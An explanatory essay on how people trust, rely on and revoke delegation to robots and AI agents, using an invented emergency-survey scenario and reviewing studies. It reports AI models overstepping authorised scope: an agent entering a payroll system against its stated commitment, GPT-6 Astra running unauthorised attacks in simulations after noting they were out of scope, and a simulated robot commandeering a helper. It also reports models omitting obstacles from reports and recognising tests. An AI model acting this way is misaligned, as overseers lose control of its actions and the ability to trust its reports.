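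The survey robot's reports make it easier to depend on. When it meets a 60-centimetre gap, which it is programmed not to enter, it sends a message at once, so Ana doesn't have to wait for a film. If an early report reduces the loss from a failed survey from 8 points to 2, sending the robot is worth 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2. This is more than the searcher's 3 points when p is above 0.417, compared with 0.611 without the reports. The calculation assumes that the robot reports every failure, so Ana now has to rely on its reports as well as its tracks. An honest person's reports would help her in the same way, but the robot is only comparing a measurement with a limit.

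The language-model agent stated a commitment and then acted against it, which the other machines cannot do. If the statement created a real commitment, then on Hawley's account the agent betrayed Ana. If it didn't, she treated a string of words as a promise, and her complaint is against the developer or herself.

She can find out whether the agent's promise helps predict its behavior without settling that question. In an invented example, she has records of 100 similar jobs. The agent wrote such a promise in 80 of them and stayed within its limits in 72 of those. It wrote no promise in the other 20 and stayed within its limits in 18. The rate is 90 percent in both groups, so the promise doesn't help her predict whether the agent will stay within its limits. If the numbers were 76 of 80 and 14 of 20, the rates would be 95 and 70 percent, and she would have good reason to check for the promise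 before letting the agent start. A human promise can be evidence in this way too, but it also gives the person who made it a new reason to act.

### What "willing" could mean

Durante defines willingness as the trustee's real intention to do the task and its readiness, by which he means organisation. Readiness is simple enough for a machine. A robot is ready if its battery is full, its map is loaded and it has no other job to do first.

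The word "intention" is harder to apply. On a thin reading, a machine is willing to do a task if it does the task whenever it is able to and nothing prevents it. Even a thermostat can be willing in this sense. Ana can estimate this kind of willingness from the machine's record, and she needs nothing more for a familiar corridor.

Ana needs a stronger interpretation of the robot's behaviour to predict what it will do somewhere new. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If the robot finds the east door blocked and drives round to the west door, Ana can predict this better by supposing that it is trying to get a film than by thinking about its motors. Supposing that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds little to knowing how its switch works.

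On the fullest reading, a willing agent understands what it has agreed to and cares about doing it. The argument from betrayal depends on something close to this reading. The weaker readings are usually enough for the social model, because Ana wants to know what the machine will do.

Ana can also test whether a machine is unable or unwilling, at least in the weaker senses. If the robot gets through the 60-centimetre gap once a technician changes its 65-centimetre rule, it had the ability all along. She could also block the language-model agent's access to the payroll system and set it the same job again. If it then completes the list from the site's records, it was able to stay within its limits the first time and left them for some other reason. If it can't complete the list, she set an impossible task, but an agent with the right disposition would still have stopped and told her so.

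### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also fallen short in how it reported its work to users.

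The model had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. But the new model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

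Ability and disposition can therefore move in opposite directions from one version of a system to the next. A single number would hide this. Suppose an older agent finishes 70 percent of its jobs and stays within its limits in 95 percent, while a newer one finishes 90 percent and stays within its limits in 80 percent. If the two factors are independent, the chance of a finished job within the limits rises from 0.665 to 0.72, so the product formula favours the newer agent. But the newer agent oversteps its limits four times as often. If a properly finished job is worth 10 points and overstepping costs 20, the older agent is worth

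10 × 0.665 − 20 × 0.05 = 5.65

points per job, and the newer one only 3.2. These figures are again invented. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a rate for how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

Disposition also varies with the situation. In OpenAI's tests on difficult or impossible tasks, the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond the authorised target, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these simulations, and the model may have recognised that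 they were simulated. Still, a customer who had read only OpenAI's figure of 0 percent would have overestimated how well GPT-6 Astra kept to its limits.

None of this establishes what GPT-6.1 Astra intended, if it intended anything. It may have misjudged its limits, which would be a failure of competence. Training may have rewarded it so strongly for finishing tasks that it carried on regardless. Or it may have been pursuing a concealed aim. OpenAI called the model's inaccurate reports deceptive, but a false report can also be a mistake, and showing deception in the full sense would require evidence that the model was trying to mislead.

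The British tests are some evidence against simple misunderstanding, though they concerned the earlier model. Eastern Eye reports that in some runs GPT-6 Astra wrote that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A person who reasoned this way would be knowingly breaking a rule, but the inference is less certain for a model because its written reasoning may not match the process that produced the action.

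Instruction-following scores don't separate disposition from ability either. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1 percent of particularly hard prompts, compared with 62.5 percent for GPT-6, according to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2*. A model that drops one of eight requirements for a meal plan may have lost track of it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In Durante's terms, cutting off access is prevention, and it means the company depends less on the models' dispositions.

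According to the company's own safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model acts on human intentions. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes those results less informative. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Ana could send a fairly weak robot because it reported when it was stuck. With an agent that leaves out obstacles, she would have to inspect the work herself or insist on a higher chance of success before delegating.

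## How experience changes the beliefs

Each survey Ana inspects gives her new evidence about the robot. The simplest way to use this evidence is to keep a tally in which every success raises her trust and every failure lowers it.

### Keeping a tally

Suppose Ana has a second robot, which has completed eight surveys and failed two. Its success rate is 8/10, or 0.80. Another success would raise the rate to 9/11, or 0.82, and another failure would lower it to 8/11, or 0.73. A failure lowers the rate by the same amount whether the robot broke a track or somebody shut a door in its path.

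A raw tally works badly for short records, because a new robot that failed its first survey would have a success rate of zero. To avoid this, statisticians add imagined results, called pseudocounts, to the real ones. If Ana expects a new robot to succeed 80 percent of the time, she could start with four imagined successes and one imagined failure. One real failure would then lower her estimate to 4/6, or 0.67. The more imagined results she starts with, the less each real one changes her estimate. If she started with 40 imagined successes and 10 imagined failures, the same real failure would lower it only to 40/51, or 0.78.

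Klein and Marx (2018), in *Generalized Trust in the Mirror*, use a rule that gives more weight to recent results. They simulated a society of strangers, in which each agent revises its trust in other people as it gains experience:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × result

The result is 1 if an encounter went well and 0 if it went badly, and s sets how strongly the agent reacts. If s is 0.2, one failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.64. The order of the results matters under this rule, though it would not in a tally. Starting from 0.80, a failure followed by a success gives 0.71, while a success followed by a failure gives 0.67.

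Neither rule takes account of why a result occurred. This does no harm in the simulation, because Klein and Marx assume that each agent either always honours trust or always abuses it. A bad result there can only come from a lasting fault in the other agent, whereas Ana's robots fail for many reasons.

People may also react differently to good and bad results. Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics*, found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. A plain tally of successes and failures can produce the same pattern. After eight successes in ten tries, a failure lowers the success rate by 0.073, four times the 0.018 by which a success raises it. The finding would count against a tally only if failures still had the stronger effect when the machine fails half the time, because a success and a failure then change the rate by equal amounts.

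### Finding the cause first

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, reject the idea that success always raises trust and failure always lowers it. They think nobody can avoid the idea as long as trust is one number, since a result can then only push the number up or down. If trust consists of several beliefs, the trustor can first decide what caused the result and then change only the belief it bears on. They call this step attribution, and their later book, *Trust Theory*, describes experience as an "interpretation process". (The 2004 paper also discusses how being trusted can change the trustee.)

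Ana first has to decide whether the cause lay in the robot or in the circumstances. Psychologists who study how people explain events add a second distinction, between lasting and temporary causes. Bernard Weiner used this distinction in the 1970s to explain how pupils react to exam results. A pupil who blames a bad mark on low ability expects another one, while a pupil who blames bad luck does not.

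Suppose Ana's first robot, with its record of 18 successful surveys out of 20, turns back in a smoky corridor. Its log shows that the camera picture went grey after six metres, and another robot turned back at the same point, so the cause is external. It is also temporary, because the fire is out and the crew has opened the windows. Ana lowers her figure for opportunity from 0.8 to 0.1 for the next half hour and keeps her other figures the same. Her degree of trust drops from 0.616 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.855 ≈ 0.077. Once the smoke has cleared, it returns to 0.616.

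The smoke counts as an external cause partly because Ana already knew that an ordinary camera can't see through it. If she had believed the robot carried a thermal camera, she would also have learned something lasting about its ability from the failure.

Now suppose the air is clear, but the robot misreads its map and films a storeroom instead of the corridor. Other robots have found the corridor, so the cause is internal. If a technician loaded the plan of the wrong floor, loading the right one will fix the problem. But if the software confuses doors that look alike, the robot will make the same mistake in any building with a row of identical doors. Ana might then lower her estimate of its ability from 0.9 to 0.6. Her trust falls to 0.41 and stays there until somebody fixes the software. In a tally, the smoke and the misread map would each have changed the record to 18 out of 21, or 0.86.

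| Cause of the failed survey | Kind of cause | What Ana changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in the corridor | external, passing | opportunity, until the smoke clears |
| Steel walls that block the radio | external, lasting | opportunity, for every survey in this building |
| Plan of the wrong floor | internal, passing | ability, until the technician loads the right plan |
| Software that confuses similar doors | internal, lasting | ability, in any building with similar doors |
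| A rule to turn back at half battery | internal, lasting | persistence, on any long route |

A success can lower trust in the same way. The robot might return with a perfect film and a log showing that its drop sensor had been dead all morning and that it avoided an open lift shaft only by chance. The tally would rise slightly, but Ana would have learned that the robot can't detect a drop. Similarly, the language-model agent that logged in to the payroll system may well have produced a complete list, but Ana still has good reason to doubt that it will keep to its limits next time. Conversely, a failed survey could raise her trust if the robot stopped because it had correctly detected a weak floor.

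### Getting the cause wrong

Logs don't always show why a robot failed. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes by comparing cases. Ana could check whether other robots fail in this corridor, whether this robot fails in other corridors, and whether it fails here every time. If every robot fails here and this one does well elsewhere, the corridor is probably the cause. But after one failure on a busy morning, she may have nothing to compare it with.

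When she doesn't know the cause, she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that smoke stopped the robot and a 30 percent chance that the door-confusing software did. Her figure for ability is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

and her trust in the robot for a smoke-free corridor is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.855 ≈ 0.554. That is below the 0.611 she needs, so she should send the searcher until someone has read the log.

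Attribution lets people make excuses for a machine. If Ana is fond of the robot, she can blame the smoke, then a door, then the crew drilling next door, and never think less of it. Counting the failures is a useful check on this. If other robots fail one survey in ten in the same buildings, an equally good robot would fail four or more out of ten only about 1.3 percent of the time. After four failures in ten surveys, she should suspect the robot, even if she has a plausible excuse for each.

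In *A Baseline Information Processing Model with Three Extensions*, trust changes in three stages, called attention, attribution and judgment. A person notices an event, decides what caused it, and updates their trust only if that explanation contradicts what they already thought. Mood affects the explanation. *An Empirical Test of How Events Turn the Cognitive Gears of Trust* compared this model with one in which trust grows incrementally, and found more support for the three stages. It adds that people never fully appraise many of the events they notice, so they may often skip attribution. Under the three-stage model, a nineteenth good survey would probably leave Ana's trust unchanged, because she already expected the robot to succeed.

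### When an assessment goes out of date

Ana's assessment of the robot can become outdated without any failure. She may want the robot to carry medicine instead of a camera, or to work in a flooded basement after a month in dry offices. Or the manufacturer may install new software overnight. The record of 18 out of 20 is still accurate, but it describes a different task, setting or, in effect, machine.

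After a software update, she could keep the record but count the old results at a quarter of their value, as 4.5 successes and 0.5 failures. Her estimate would still be 0.90, but she would be less sure of it. One new failure would lower it to 4.5/6, or 0.75, instead of 0.86.

Ana has to guess how much to discount her earlier beliefs, but she can guess better if she knows what has changed. A new radio driver has little to do with climbing over rubble, while a new route planner affects almost everything the robot does. She may also need to discount some beliefs more than others. OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its limits, so a customer relying on an old record would have misjudged both.

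Ana can reassess the robot on a schedule or in response to particular events. If she checks it after every 20 surveys, a change at a random moment leaves her relying on an outdated assessment for about ten surveys on average. Most of the time, she will also be checking a robot that hasn't changed. A test drive after each software update would catch a bad update before the next survey. Other sensible triggers are an unfamiliar kind of building, a near miss, or behaviour that nobody on the team can explain.

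Triggers work badly for slow changes. If a battery loses a little capacity every month, no single event prompts Ana to check it. She can also miss a trigger because she doesn't know about it, for instance if a company changes the language model behind her agent without telling her. A regular check would eventually catch both problems. Since a test drive takes a few minutes and a failed survey may delay an evacuation, she should probably test the robot after every update and inspect the battery once a month.

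A bad result in one of these checks may lead her to stop relying on the robot, but she could also have it repaired or give it easier corridors.

### An assistant with uneven skills

Users of general-purpose AI frequently switch tasks, often within the same chat window. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how these switches affect people's beliefs. The "controlled simulations" in the paper's subtitle refer only to the AI. The 240 participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies.

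Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks with what seemed to be one AI assistant, whose answers were scripted. The answers were right 30 percent of the time when it looked for grammar mistakes, 60 percent when it planned a day trip, and 90 percent when it answered questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

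Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. The researchers used these replies to estimate how many pseudocounts, or imagined earlier results, each person's starting belief was worth. For example, someone who starts at 60, and would move to 65 after a right answer and 52.5 after a wrong one, is reasoning as though she had already seen seven results. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then determines how far each real answer should move her.

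On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the rule required given their own hypothetical replies. This figure comes from the 3,430 updates for which those replies passed a strict check. With looser checks, it was between 0.47 and 0.49.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that people attend to only part of the evidence. Another explanation, based on the three-stage model, is that people didn't change their beliefs when they couldn't tell why the AI had gone wrong. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers placed the errors at random and participants learned only whether each answer was correct.

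Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next task was 3.0 points higher on average. The increase was 4.3 points in a simpler statistical model that did not give each participant their own baseline. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no further effect once the researchers accounted for the person's belief.

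The participants carried over some of the 10 points. They would have carried over all 10 if they had kept one running estimate for the whole assistant, and none if they had kept a separate one for each task. They also expected the AI to do better at planning trips and answering questions about pictures than at grammar, before they had seen it do either, so they were evidently judging the task as well as the assistant.

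According to Biswas and colleagues, a rational user would have started afresh with each task. This seems too strict, because the same system was apparently doing all three tasks, and a mistake in one can be a sign of poor workmanship in the others. If a robot's tracks had failed twice, Ana could reasonably worry about its arm, because the same factory built both. Carrying beliefs over from one task to the next misled people in this experiment because the script had set the system's accuracy separately for each task, which they probably had no way of knowing.

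The odds that a participant delegated were about 21 percent higher when their belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14 percent lower when their confidence in their own answer was 10 points higher. These percentages are converted from the coefficients of a model that included both measures. The threshold for relying would predict the second effect, since a person who can do a task well has a better alternative to the machine.

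These averages may describe few actual people. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector, and found three types of people who differed in how their trust changed over time. So Ana and her deputy could watch the same 20 surveys and end up trusting the robot to different degrees.

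### A robot that left the planned route

To test whether causes matter, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, varied what people knew about those causes. Each of the 82 participants, most of them university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. The robot chose the route, and the participant counted barrels that might contain bombs.

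In a training mission, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, it left the planned route before the river came into view. Half the participants had heard spoken progress reports throughout, and now heard that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, the robot changed course in silence. At the end, about half of each group read that the team had arrived two minutes early. The others read that the riverbed had quicksand, the team had missed the helicopter and the mission had failed.

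Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 7 at four points in the mission. Right after the turn, ratings held steady in the group that had heard the explanation, but the silent group's average was 1.2 points lower. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 0.8. After they learned how the mission had ended, people in the successful teams rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people in the failed ones.

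The ratings after the turn are the best evidence for attribution in either experiment. Both groups had seen the same turn, and the robot had not yet succeeded or failed, so there was no result to add to a tally. Only the people given no reason for the turn lowered their ratings. The group given a reason was also the only one to hear the robot speak, but the routine reports during training had made no difference to the ratings, so the voice alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

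The turn and the outcome also affected ratings of ability more than ratings of integrity, and the turn left ratings of benevolence almost unchanged. This pattern fits a model of trust as a set of separate beliefs better than a model of trust as a single number. However, small differences in the benevolence ratings mean little, because people in the teams that would later succeed already rated the robot as more benevolent before the turn, which can only have been chance.

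The reaction to the outcome looks more like a tally of successes and failures. Kox and colleagues expected people who had heard the explanation to be more forgiving if the mission failed, but the outcome moved the ratings by a similar amount in both groups. With about 20 people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Attribution may also not predict forgiveness here, because the robot had said that the river was dry, and people who heard this explanation then knew of a specific mistake it had made.

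Participants heading for quicksand heard the same explanation as those about to arrive early, and at first it kept trust ratings steady in both groups. A wrong explanation can therefore prevent a justified fall in trust. When Ana's robot gives a reason for leaving its route, she should check that reason when she can. The messages may not add much to her work, since people who received them reported no greater workload and counted the barrels just as well. Participants had to stay with the robot throughout, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation would make anyone more willing to keep relying on it.

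Both sets of results are evidence against a single tally, and those of Kox and colleagues support attribution as an explanation of how people react to surprising behaviour. Neither experiment shows that people work through the steps Ana took with the smoke and the map. Researchers could test this by adapting Biswas and colleagues' design so that participants learn whether each of the AI's wrong answers came from a blurred photograph or a misread question. If participants use attribution, their estimates for clear photographs should fall after misread questions but hardly change after blurred photographs. If they keep a tally, both kinds of error should lower those estimates equally.

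## Withdrawing reliance and revoking delegation

Ana often learns something new about a robot when it is already at work and other people have begun to act on her plan. She then has to decide whether to withdraw reliance, which means dropping her intention to rely on the robot, and whether to revoke the delegation, which means ending the authority she gave it with the task. People usually do both at once, but either can happen without the other.

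Suppose Ana stops counting on the robot's film and sends the searcher down the corridor after all. She lets the robot carry on because a second film might be useful later. She has withdrawn her reliance but not revoked the delegation, so the robot is still allowed to open doors on the ground floor, including one that is keeping smoke away from the searcher.

The opposite case can arise if the robot's permission to open doors lasts only twenty minutes and runs out while it waits for a crew to clear some rubble. Nobody tells Ana, so she keeps the engineer at the monitor and the evacuees near the corridor. The robot has stopped at a closed door that it no longer has the authority to open, but Ana still intends to rely on it, and her plan depends on it.

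Sometimes there is no authority to revoke. If Ana has been counting on another team's hourly pass without telling them, she can only change her own plan.

### Three reasons to drop an intention

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, explained what an intention is by setting out when an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition. An agent with a persistent goal believes that something is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps this goal until it believes one of three things:

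1. The goal has been reached.
2. The goal can never be reached.
3. The reason for having the goal is gone.

In their account, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it while knowing throughout that one was doing it.

Ana wants a film of the corridor so that the evacuees can leave through it. She can drop this goal if a forgotten security camera turns out to have already filmed the ceiling, if the ceiling collapses and blocks the corridor, or if the evacuees leave by another exit. An agent that stops only for the first two reasons is called "fanatically" committed. If Ana were committed in this way, she would keep sending robots into the corridor even after the evacuees had left by another exit.

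These examples leave out the most common case, in which the robot merely becomes less likely to succeed. The film is still possible, and the evacuees still need it. But Ana relies on the robot because it is a better choice than the searcher. If that stops being true, she loses her reason to rely on the robot and stops doing so, but she keeps the goal of getting the film.

The definition doesn't specify when the robot has stopped being the better choice, so the person relying on it still has to compare its chances with those of the alternatives. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it would be better if an agent's priorities could change over time and the agent could drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

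### The duty to tell the partner

When two people work together, one of them may have a good reason to stop that the other doesn't know about. Levesque and colleagues illustrate the problem with a convoy of two cars. One driver leads the other until the follower knows his way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up the goal of leading him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off. If the follower recognises his own street, he can park without telling the leader.

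The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. If the leader makes an unexpected turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that the leader is lost, and each may go his own way. Good intentions on both sides don't prevent this, because each driver has to guess whether the other has given up on the convoy.

A joint commitment is therefore defined so that a private discovery doesn't fully release either partner. A partner who finds out that the goal has been reached or is impossible gives it up, but takes on the goal of making the discovery known to both. This second goal provably lasts until both partners know, and each knows that the other knows. Meanwhile, each can assume that the other is either still working or about to report, so the follower has no reason to give up at the first odd turn.

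If Ana no longer needs a film and says nothing, a searcher may stay under a cracked ceiling for no reason. A simple robot has no expectations to disappoint, so a command to return is enough. But the engineer and the evacuees have planned around its survey, so she should tell them too. The trustee has the same duty. If the robot finds that it can't pass the rubble, it should report this at once rather than leave Ana to infer it from an overdue film.

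The definition gives a partner the goal of reporting success or impossibility, but it doesn't cover a partner who privately decides that the reason is gone. Ana does this when she loses confidence in a searcher and quietly gives his job to someone else. The searcher needs to know this just as much as he would need to know that the corridor had collapsed, so it seems right to extend the duty to report to this case.

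Levesque and colleagues also assume that the partners can always reach each other, which is unrealistic in a damaged building. They mention that partners can get round this by agreeing on an expiry date. If Ana and the searcher agree that the survey is off unless she renews the order by 11:30, both will know at 11:30 that it has ended, even if the radio is dead.

### Why stopping has a lower threshold than starting

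When Ana decided to send the robot, her degree of trust was 0.616, just above the 0.611 she needed to start. The searcher has since gone to the stairwell. The robot is about to set off when she hears that it broke off a survey in another building this morning, and nobody yet knows why. She lowers her belief in its persistence from 0.9 to 0.8, and her degree of trust falls to

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.547

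She would not choose this robot now if she were starting afresh. But fetching the searcher back and rearranging everyone's work would cost her 1.5 points (another invented figure), so the searcher is now worth 1.5 points instead of 3. Carrying on with the robot is better if

18p − 8 > 1.5

which holds when p is above 9.5/18, or 0.528. At 0.547 the robot is worth about 1.85 points, so she should carry on, though not by much.

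If Ana's estimate is between 0.528 and 0.611, she should keep relying on a robot that is already part of her plan but should not start relying on one that isn't. Many heating systems have a similar gap, switching on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that they don't keep switching at 20. If Ana used a single threshold and her estimate crossed it five times in a morning, she would lose 7.5 points from the changes, more than twice what she expected to gain from the survey.

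Carrying on is sound here because the 1.5 points are a future loss she can still avoid. The ten minutes she spent arranging the survey don't count, because they are gone whatever she does next. Suppose the searcher finds the stairwell empty and comes back of his own accord, so sending him to the corridor would now lose her no extra points. The threshold returns to 0.611, and she would give up 3 − 1.85 = 1.15 points by keeping the robot. Keeping it anyway because she has put so much work into the plan would be mere inertia.

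Progress, unlike effort already spent, is a reason to continue relying on a machine. Once the robot has set off, Ana no longer has to allow for the chance that it won't start, and her trust rises from 0.547 to 0.576. If it then gets past the rubble, and the rest of the corridor is clear, her trust rises to 0.72. She then has more reason to keep relying on the robot because fewer things can still go wrong.

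All this assumes that Ana reconsiders, which also takes time. *Resolutions and Strength of Will*, a student dissertation that draws on Holton and Bratman, treats the stability of an intention as a threshold for new information. News below this threshold does not prompt a person to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have changed her mind. Ana can sensibly ignore a little extra dust. If she also ignored the news of the abandoned survey, she could end up relying on a robot whose chances had fallen well below 0.528, because she never worked them out.

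The lower threshold also doesn't apply to harms that Ana refuses to risk at all. If she learned that the robot would have to squeeze past a prop holding up the ceiling over trapped people, her cap on damage would rule out continuing, however hard it would be to change the plan.

### Intervening without giving up

To withdraw a delegation, Ana has to find out in time that something is wrong and be able to intervene. Suppose the robot drives at half a metre per second. Its pictures reach her four seconds late, she takes three seconds to react, and her command takes another second to arrive. The robot therefore travels four metres between recording a hazard and stopping. If its camera can't make out an open lift shaft until it is three metres away, the robot will fall in before Ana can stop it. At 0.2 metres per second it would travel only 1.6 metres, and she could save it. A speed limit can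 thus let her withdraw a delegation that she could not otherwise revoke in time.

To revoke a task delegated to a robot, a person needs both timely feedback and a way to send commands. A radio link that carries pictures out of a building but no commands in doesn't let the person stop the robot, and a stop button is of little use if the robot sends its first report after it has finished.

If Ana has both, she can do more than stop the robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five ways to intervene in a delegated task.

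| Intervention | What happens to the task | Ana's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | it ends | she calls the robot back because the evacuees have left |
| Substitute | someone else takes over part or all of it | a crew member steers the robot past the rubble |
| Correct | it becomes a different task | she has the robot film the lobby instead |
| Specify or loosen | the trustor prescribes more of the method, or less | she tells it to keep to the left-hand wall, or lets it choose its own door |
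| Repair | it stays the same, and someone adds an action that helps it succeed | a searcher puts a radio relay at the corner |

Loosening the delegation makes sense if the instructions caused the trouble. For example, a robot that is stuck because Ana told it to use a blocked door needs more freedom.

In the calculation above, Ana compared only carrying on unchanged with switching to the searcher. Suppose she learns that the robot broke off this morning's survey because a second operator called it away. She can radio him and get him to leave it alone, which would take time worth half a point. If that makes her certain that the robot will persist, her trust rises to 0.684 and the plan is worth 4.3 − 0.5 = 3.8 points, about twice as much as carrying on unchanged. Attribution is therefore useful here, provided that Ana has time to find the cause.

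### Handing decisions back to someone who isn't ready

Substitution is risky when the machine starts it. Suppose the robot begins to slide on loose rubble and passes the steering to a crew member who has been looking at another screen. He needs twenty seconds to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing, but it crashes at the bottom after five, while he is formally in control.

A robot that stopped on level floor and asked for help before it reached the slope would give him those twenty seconds. It should also stay responsible for holding its position until he confirms that he has taken over. As with the convoy, a handover is complete only when both sides know who has the task. Before that, there may be nobody steering, or two controllers giving opposite commands. Waiting isn't always safe, though, since a drone with a nearly flat battery, for example, can't hover until somebody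 answers.

The crew member may also be out of practice, because the robot usually does the steering itself.

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis, offers some indirect evidence about unready people. Thirty participants each led two simulated robots through a search-and-rescue game. When a robot found a victim or an obstacle, it often asked the leader in a chat window what to do and waited for the answer. Some participants complained that the robots had gone quiet. Judging from the logs, the robots may still have been waiting because the leader had missed a question or pressed "remove" instead of "rescue". One participant felt they could lose control at any time because the robot might stop asking.

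The experiment mainly tested whether a robot can win back trust by giving up authority. About four minutes into the game, the more independent robot took the leader's helper robot for a job of its own without asking. Afterwards it promised to do better. For half the participants, it also began recommending actions instead of announcing them, and it offered a button that stopped it from calling on the helper.

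Average trust continued to fall in both groups after the robot's promise, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The simulation became much slower towards the end, which may have annoyed people in both groups. With only 15 participants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Nine of the 15 leaders who had the button used it to impose the ban. Eight later lifted the ban, and five of those eight then imposed it again. These leaders temporarily took back one part of the delegation and kept the rest of the team's arrangements, which they could not have done if they had only been able to switch the robot off.

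### Following a revocation down the chain

A software agent's authority is often harder to end than a robot's, because the agent can pass work to others. Suppose Ana asks her language-model agent to arrange buses for the evacuees. It gives the job to a booking agent, which reserves three buses and queues a message to confirm them at noon. The evacuees then leave on foot, so Ana cancels the job at 11:40. Her agent acknowledges the cancellation, and she revokes its login and sees its program close. The booking agent's queued message still confirms the buses at noon, and the fire service has to pay for them.

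Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a counterexample to show that delegated work can continue even after a cancellation is acknowledged, a login is revoked and a program closes. The acknowledgement means only that one system has accepted the request or tried to carry it out. Revoking a login blocks further use of that login, but a booking agent may have its own. Work that a program has already handed on can continue elsewhere after the program closes.

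*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out other problems that revocation can leave behind. An agent may keep a copy of data after losing the right to read the original, or it may place an order twice because it never received confirmation that the first one went through.

Ibrahim and Li's software checks for a valid delegation whenever an agent requests access, so it would refuse the booking agent's new requests. But the bus company accepted the reservation before Ana changed her mind. If the company doesn't check her authority again at noon, the earlier check makes no difference.

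Ana can't solve the problem by having the booking agent shut down, because another commander is using it too. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. Zhu and Wang also want to preserve this access, but under their condition the booking agent may continue the other commander's work and may not finish Ana's job merely because it still works for him. If he had separately authorised the same three buses, the booking could go ahead, provided the system recorded that it now rested on his authority alone.

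Their procedure for ending one person's authority has roughly four parts:

1. A central record retires Ana's authority, and from then on nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each outside service sets up a barrier at the point where an order takes effect, and refuses any later order that depends on the retired authority.
3. The system traces every subtask, login, queued message and reservation under that authority. Each must have ended, taken effect before the barrier went up, or moved to another valid authority.
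4. The system compares the messages that each service sent with those that the others received. Otherwise two services could both correctly report that they had nothing outstanding while a message was on its way from one to the other.

Revocation under this procedure takes time. If Ana's authority ends in the central record at 11:40 but the bus company's barrier does not start blocking orders under that authority until 11:45, an order that arrives at 11:43 still takes effect, and the system has to report it.

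Revocation has three possible results: no further order can take effect under Ana's authority, something is known to be still live, or the system can't determine which is true. Zhu and Wang insist that a timeout must never count as success. If a bus company's computers could neither block an order nor report its status, Ana would get the third result and have to telephone the company.

The researchers proved that the procedure is safe under stated assumptions and tested it on simulated cases without real outside services. A late action went through in two runs that used only a cancellation and in one that only retired the authority centrally. It was refused in two runs that added barriers. These tests support the logic of the design, but they don't show whether bus companies, banks and email providers would build the barriers, and Ana cannot make them do so.

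Even a complete revocation doesn't undo what has already happened. If the company confirmed the buses at 11:43, somebody has to cancel them, and cancelling is a new action that needs its own authority. If Ana revokes all her agent's permissions at once, it can no longer cancel them. She may do better to revoke its permission to book but leave its permission to cancel. Physical actions raise a similar problem. If the robot is holding up a roller shutter while a searcher crawls under it, an immediate stop could drop the shutter on him, so she should order it to finish and then stop.

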